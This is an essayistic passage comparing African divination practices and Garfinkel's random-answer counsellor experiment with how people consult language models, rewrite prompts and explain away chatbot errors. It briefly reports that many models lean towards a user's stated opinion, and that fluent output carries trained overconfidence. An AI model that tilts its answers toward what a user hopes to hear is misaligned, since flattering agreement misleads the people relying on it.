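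Agreement among copies of a model also means less than agreement among neighbours. Smolin and Wilder could often predict a run's answers from another run of the same model, even when the two had reasoned differently before answering. Asking a second copy is a little like asking the poison oracle again with the same packet of poison. In He and colleagues' study, debates between two copies often failed to remove entrenchment. Different models might correct one another better, but they were presumably trained on much of the same text.

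Researchers could test this directly by giving a group of agents an unreliable tool and a shared notebook for several weeks. They could then see whether one agent's excuse for a failure spread to the others, and whether the group's trust in the tool fell as failures accumulated. If the excuse spread and further failures no longer lowered the group's trust, the agents would have a shared way of protecting a belief. Fenoglio would want more before granting them standing, such as agents losing the right to be heard after a bad excuse, but leaves open whether future institutions could provide it.

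### What keeps a model's failures apart

In the Zande case, arrangements outside any one mind stopped failures adding up. Some of these have counterparts for language models.

| Zande arrangement | Nearest counterpart for a model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Families hid whose death had completed their vengeance | Conversations are separate, and the weights do not change between them | Without saved notes, the model has no record of earlier failures |
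| Only the prince heard from every family | The developer collects feedback from many users | The developer can count failures and train on them |
| The king's oracle settled disputes | No model has the final word | People can check an answer elsewhere |
| People seldom asked about things they could soon check | Researchers ask thousands of questions with known answers | Failures become published error rates |

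A model without saved notes therefore has the fourth feature in a strong form. It never receives its failures together, so it couldn't weigh them together even if it were disposed to. But this separation removes the model's successes along with its failures, so it doesn't favour any particular belief. The secrecy of Zande families, by contrast, specifically hid the verdicts that contradicted one another. It also required every family to keep its own secret, while the model's separation needs no cooperation.

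For people who study models, the fourth feature is mostly missing. Evans-Pritchard could only estimate how often double tests failed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues could count a model's contradictions. A developer is like a Zande prince in hearing about failures from everyone, and may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about them, but it can't stop outsiders from testing a model that is on sale. (Whether ordinary users keep any count is another matter.)

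Developers can also replace a model, and its error rates then apply to a model that few people still use. This resembles throwing out a bad packet of poison and trusting the next one. Azande tested each new packet too, but they checked only that it killed some fowls and spared others, whereas researchers can test whether a new model's answers are right.

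## Do people who consult AI explain away its failures?

In a Zande consultation, the men who asked the oracle questions also explained its failures. Users of language models might resemble them, even if the models do not, because users also put questions to something whose workings they can't see and have to decide what to blame if the answer turns out wrong.

### A counsellor who answered at random

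The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran an experiment in which students unknowingly consulted something very like an oracle. Zeitlyn recounts in *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* that the students described their problems over an intercom to a supposed counsellor, who answered only yes or no. After each answer they recorded their thoughts. The answers followed a random sequence that was fixed in advance and was the same for every student.

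One student was Jewish, and his family disliked his dating a girl who was not. He asked whether he should keep seeing her, and the answer was no. He decided that his father's dislike might grow, or that an outsider could see something he had missed. A physics student who asked whether to change his subject was also told no, and he took it as advice to stay. Eight questions later he asked whether he would get a degree, and the answer was no again, so the earlier advice no longer made sense. He asked what he should do, and then, "Are you still there?" The experimenter departed from the script to say yes.

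Students generally explained contradictions away. They supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know enough about the problem, or that they had put the question badly. Some considered that the answers might be random, but they didn't test this, and they stopped worrying when the answers made sense. Those who became suspicious did not want to continue.

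These students had no tradition of consulting oracles, so people evidently don't need one to produce explanations like these. They did have good reason to trust the counsellor, since the experimenters had told them he was real. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in Garfinkel's yes-or-no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers, and connects this with the extra work they did to make sense of what they heard. If that is right, a user's satisfaction with an answer is poor evidence of its quality.

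### Contradictions in Mambila spider divination

Zeitlyn used Garfinkel's experiment to explain how Mambila diviners in Cameroon deal with conflicting answers. Each question has two possible answers, and a diviner waits about twenty minutes before checking the leaves to see which one the spider has chosen. Because of this wait, diviners may consult several spiders at once, which also lets them ask more than one spider the same question.

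In January 1987 Zeitlyn recorded a six-hour session of forty-two questions about a girl with malaria. Her father, Wong, had gone to an experienced elder called Bi. They wanted to know whether witchcraft had made her ill, and whether a *sua*, an oath that binds people not to cause illness, would protect her. Late in the session, one answer favoured the oath over other treatments, but the next indicated that the oath would not end the problem.

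The men concluded that witchcraft was involved and asked whether the witch was a man or a woman. The answer was a woman, which fitted earlier answers about trouble among the women of Wong's house, where his wife and a kinswoman were quarrelling over a field. People often take a sua oath in such quarrels. The men then asked whether the oath would be enough, or whether somebody had also buried harmful medicine that would go on working. While they waited, they checked a spider they had consulted earlier and found another answer against the oath. But the next two answers supported it, and from then on the men ignored the contradictions.

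Zeitlyn concludes that the diviners treated a contradiction as a rejection of their question, as when someone answers "Shall we go to the pub?" with "Have you looked in your diary?" De Vos (2017), in *The Logic of Divinatory Reasoning*, reaches a similar view after comparing Mambila sessions with records of the student experiment. An oracle that can only answer yes or no can't qualify its answer, so a diviner may take "no" to mean "no, unless". The Zande men who asked benge about Bamina similarly took a void result as a clue about his enemy.

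Reformulating the question can bring up possibilities that nobody had considered, but it doesn't make a random source more accurate. Three of the five answers about Wong's oath supported it and two did not, which is about what coin tosses would produce, though the diviners could fairly object that the questions were not identical. If somebody asks a random source the same yes-or-no question until two answers in a row agree, they will ask it three times on average, and the final answer will be wrong half the time.

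Zeitlyn rejects the cynical view that diviners carry on until they get the result they want, because it ignores how carefully they reason. They may well reason carefully, but if they stop as soon as the answers make sense, the answers will sometimes make sense only by chance.

### Rewriting a prompt

Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot often rewrites the *prompt*, the text they gave the model, and tries again. In *Large language models in everyday life*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2024) propose studying this with methods that grew out of Garfinkel's work. They suggest that the spread of language models may be the greatest natural experiment in how people make sense of things since Garfinkel's own experiments.

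In *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, Dingemanse (2026) argues that people make sense of nonsense that reaches them as an interaction, from divination and horoscopes to the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and current language models. Language models are especially hard to resist because their fluent output, trained overconfidence and conversational design exploit the habits people use to understand one another. He thinks this applies to researchers too.

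This is a plausible account of why people find models convincing, but it doesn't show that people supply all the meaning they find in the replies. Garfinkel's students supplied everything that connected the answers to their problems, whereas a language model computes its reply from the question, and the reply is often correct.

Rewriting a prompt can also improve the answer because it changes the model's input, whereas rewording a question presumably doesn't affect what a spider does with the leaves. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that errors varied with both the chatbot and the type of prompt. In Lee's authorship test, adding one reminder made GPT-5.6 Sol considerably more accurate. So unlike a man who blamed a witch for a void test, a user who blames the prompt may be right.

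However, a new prompt can also reveal what the user hopes to hear. Many models lean towards a user's stated opinion, which neither a random counsellor nor a spider oracle can do. Someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the answer seems right may therefore be leading the model to that answer.

### Asking DeepSeek for a fortune

Some people use language models literally as oracles. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 232 posts and 23,340 comments on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. People asked about romance, jobs, exams and the best time to try for a rare item in a computer game. Many used *Bazi*, a Chinese system for reading a person's fate from the time of their birth.

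About 43 per cent of the comments expressed some belief in the readings and 18 per cent expressed disbelief, while the rest were neutral or unclear. These figures don't represent Chinese users in general, since people with no interest in fortune-telling seldom join such discussions. A DeepSeek model sorted the comments, and its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human coders. Some of the disbelieving comments came from professional fortune-tellers advertising their own services.

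When a reading was wrong, users often tried to improve the prompt. Between 10 and 25 per cent of comments on most topics asked for, offered or discussed prompts. One user advised another who was getting vague lottery predictions to "keep correcting and refining". When another user got different readings from identical requests, someone replied, "Try it again with GPT." Li and colleagues say that people frequently explained failures by auxiliary hypotheses, such as a bad prompt, but give no count.

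Users often protected their belief in divination rather than in the model. One complained that DeepSeek had drawn up a Bazi chart entirely wrongly, as anyone with a little knowledge could see. This user criticized DeepSeek but took Bazi for granted, much as Azande could blame a bad packet of poison without doubting benge. Professional diviners similarly said that a model could learn the rules of divination but lacked spiritual power. No improvement in the model would disprove that explanation, which also protects the diviners' income.

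Other users counted contradictions against the oracle, which Azande seldom did. They asked DeepSeek the same question in separate conversations, got opposite answers, and concluded that it was unreliable. "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers," one wrote. Another compared two models' readings of the same birth chart and decided to believe neither. They also posted the contradictions from these double tests publicly, whereas Zande families kept their verdicts to themselves.

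They also asked questions that events could soon settle. One user pointed out on 8 April that a job offer due by the 7th had not come. But such questions don't help much if nobody keeps a record. An interviewee said that her boyfriend often drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had committed a traffic violation that day. Sometimes it told him he would definitely get a ticket. Other times it said the police might have seen him but were too lazy to give him one, which is hard to refute if no ticket arrives. She thought its answers had almost always been right.

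Li and colleagues think that people remember when the AI was right and forget when it was wrong, and that they are more likely to post about a striking success. Users can also avoid failures by asking again until they are satisfied. Li and colleagues cite research by Ling, who describes people adding details and adjusting the prompt until DeepSeek tells them something they want to believe.

Sometimes there is no failure to explain. For *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed tarot readers who use AI to interpret their cards. The cards fall at random and have no causal connection with the question, so there is no correct interpretation. The readers looked for an interpretation that resonated with them. They could reject one that did not, but this would not be evidence that the model had made a false prediction.

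### Whether people notice errors and lose trust

People have to notice an error before they can explain it away. *Plausibility as Failure* found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. When both fowls died in the Zande oracle's two tests, the contradiction was obvious, but most chatbot users see only one answer and have no second test to compare it with.

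*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) reports that students know chatbots invent things but generally don't know how often. Researchers publish error rates, but these don't help students who haven't seen them. The paper also cites cases in which students trusted a chatbot too little and did worse as a result.

Some evidence suggests that visible failures reduce trust. Eisenmann and colleagues note that people eventually stop trying to repair a conversation with a machine, and may judge it incompetent after several failed attempts. In a 2015 study of statistical forecasts, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen a computer model make errors were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this *algorithm aversion*. It is nearly the opposite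 of the Zande pattern, though their participants were not using a chatbot that could apologise or suggest rephrasing the question.

When people do blame someone for an AI's error, they may be specific about whom. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, many participants distinguished the system's code from its programmers and others with a stake in it. Blaming a programmer could be a way to keep trusting AI in general, but it could also be correct. To judge whether the next answer will be better, a user has to ask what caused the last error.

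### Excuses that users can check

A user who blames a wrong answer on an unclear prompt can test that explanation by trying the old and new wordings repeatedly. One correct answer from the new wording is not enough, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. If a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time however it is worded, a new wording tried after a wrong answer will appear to have solved the problem 60 per cent of the time. The wording probably wasn't to blame if the old version is right in 12 of 20 attempts and the new one in 13, but it probably was if the new one is right in 19.

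Most of the other explanations that came up in the study of DeepSeek can be checked too.

| What people blamed | How someone could check |
| --- | --- |
| The prompt | Try the old and new prompts repeatedly on questions with known answers |
| The choice of model | Give the same questions to another model and count the errors |
| DeepSeek's faulty Bazi chart | Compare the chart with one calculated by the standard rules |
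| DeepSeek having learned only some of the formulas so far | Repeat the failed questions when a new version comes out |
| A machine's lack of spiritual energy | No independent check |

The first four checks can show whether the model follows Bazi's rules or gives better answers than before, but they can't make Bazi good at predicting exam results. To find out whether it is, someone would have to record its predictions and compare them with the results.

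In ordinary uses, the task itself may provide a check on the AI's answers. CASTAC, an association of anthropologists who study science and computing, published a blog post about programmers who consulted ChatGPT in 2023 while translating code between programming languages. The post compares ChatGPT to a mechanical oracle because it always gives an answer. But the programmers also used more established sources and could run the translated code, so they could check ChatGPT's answers without asking ChatGPT. Azande who suspected that witchcraft was spoiling a poison test sometimes asked the same poison whether it was.

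If a wrong answer really can be blamed on the prompt's wording, users should also be less sure of the model's right answers, because another small change in wording might make those wrong. In Lee's test, Claude Fable 5 became less accurate when Lee told it, correctly, where the texts came from. A user who blames bad answers on the prompt but credits good ones to the model is as selective as Boudry's astrologer was about failed forecasts.

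Blaming an old version is often reasonable, because newer models tend to make fewer errors. But developers release new models so often that a user could dismiss every failure this way. Keeping a list of the failed questions and asking each new version the same ones would show which errors had been fixed.
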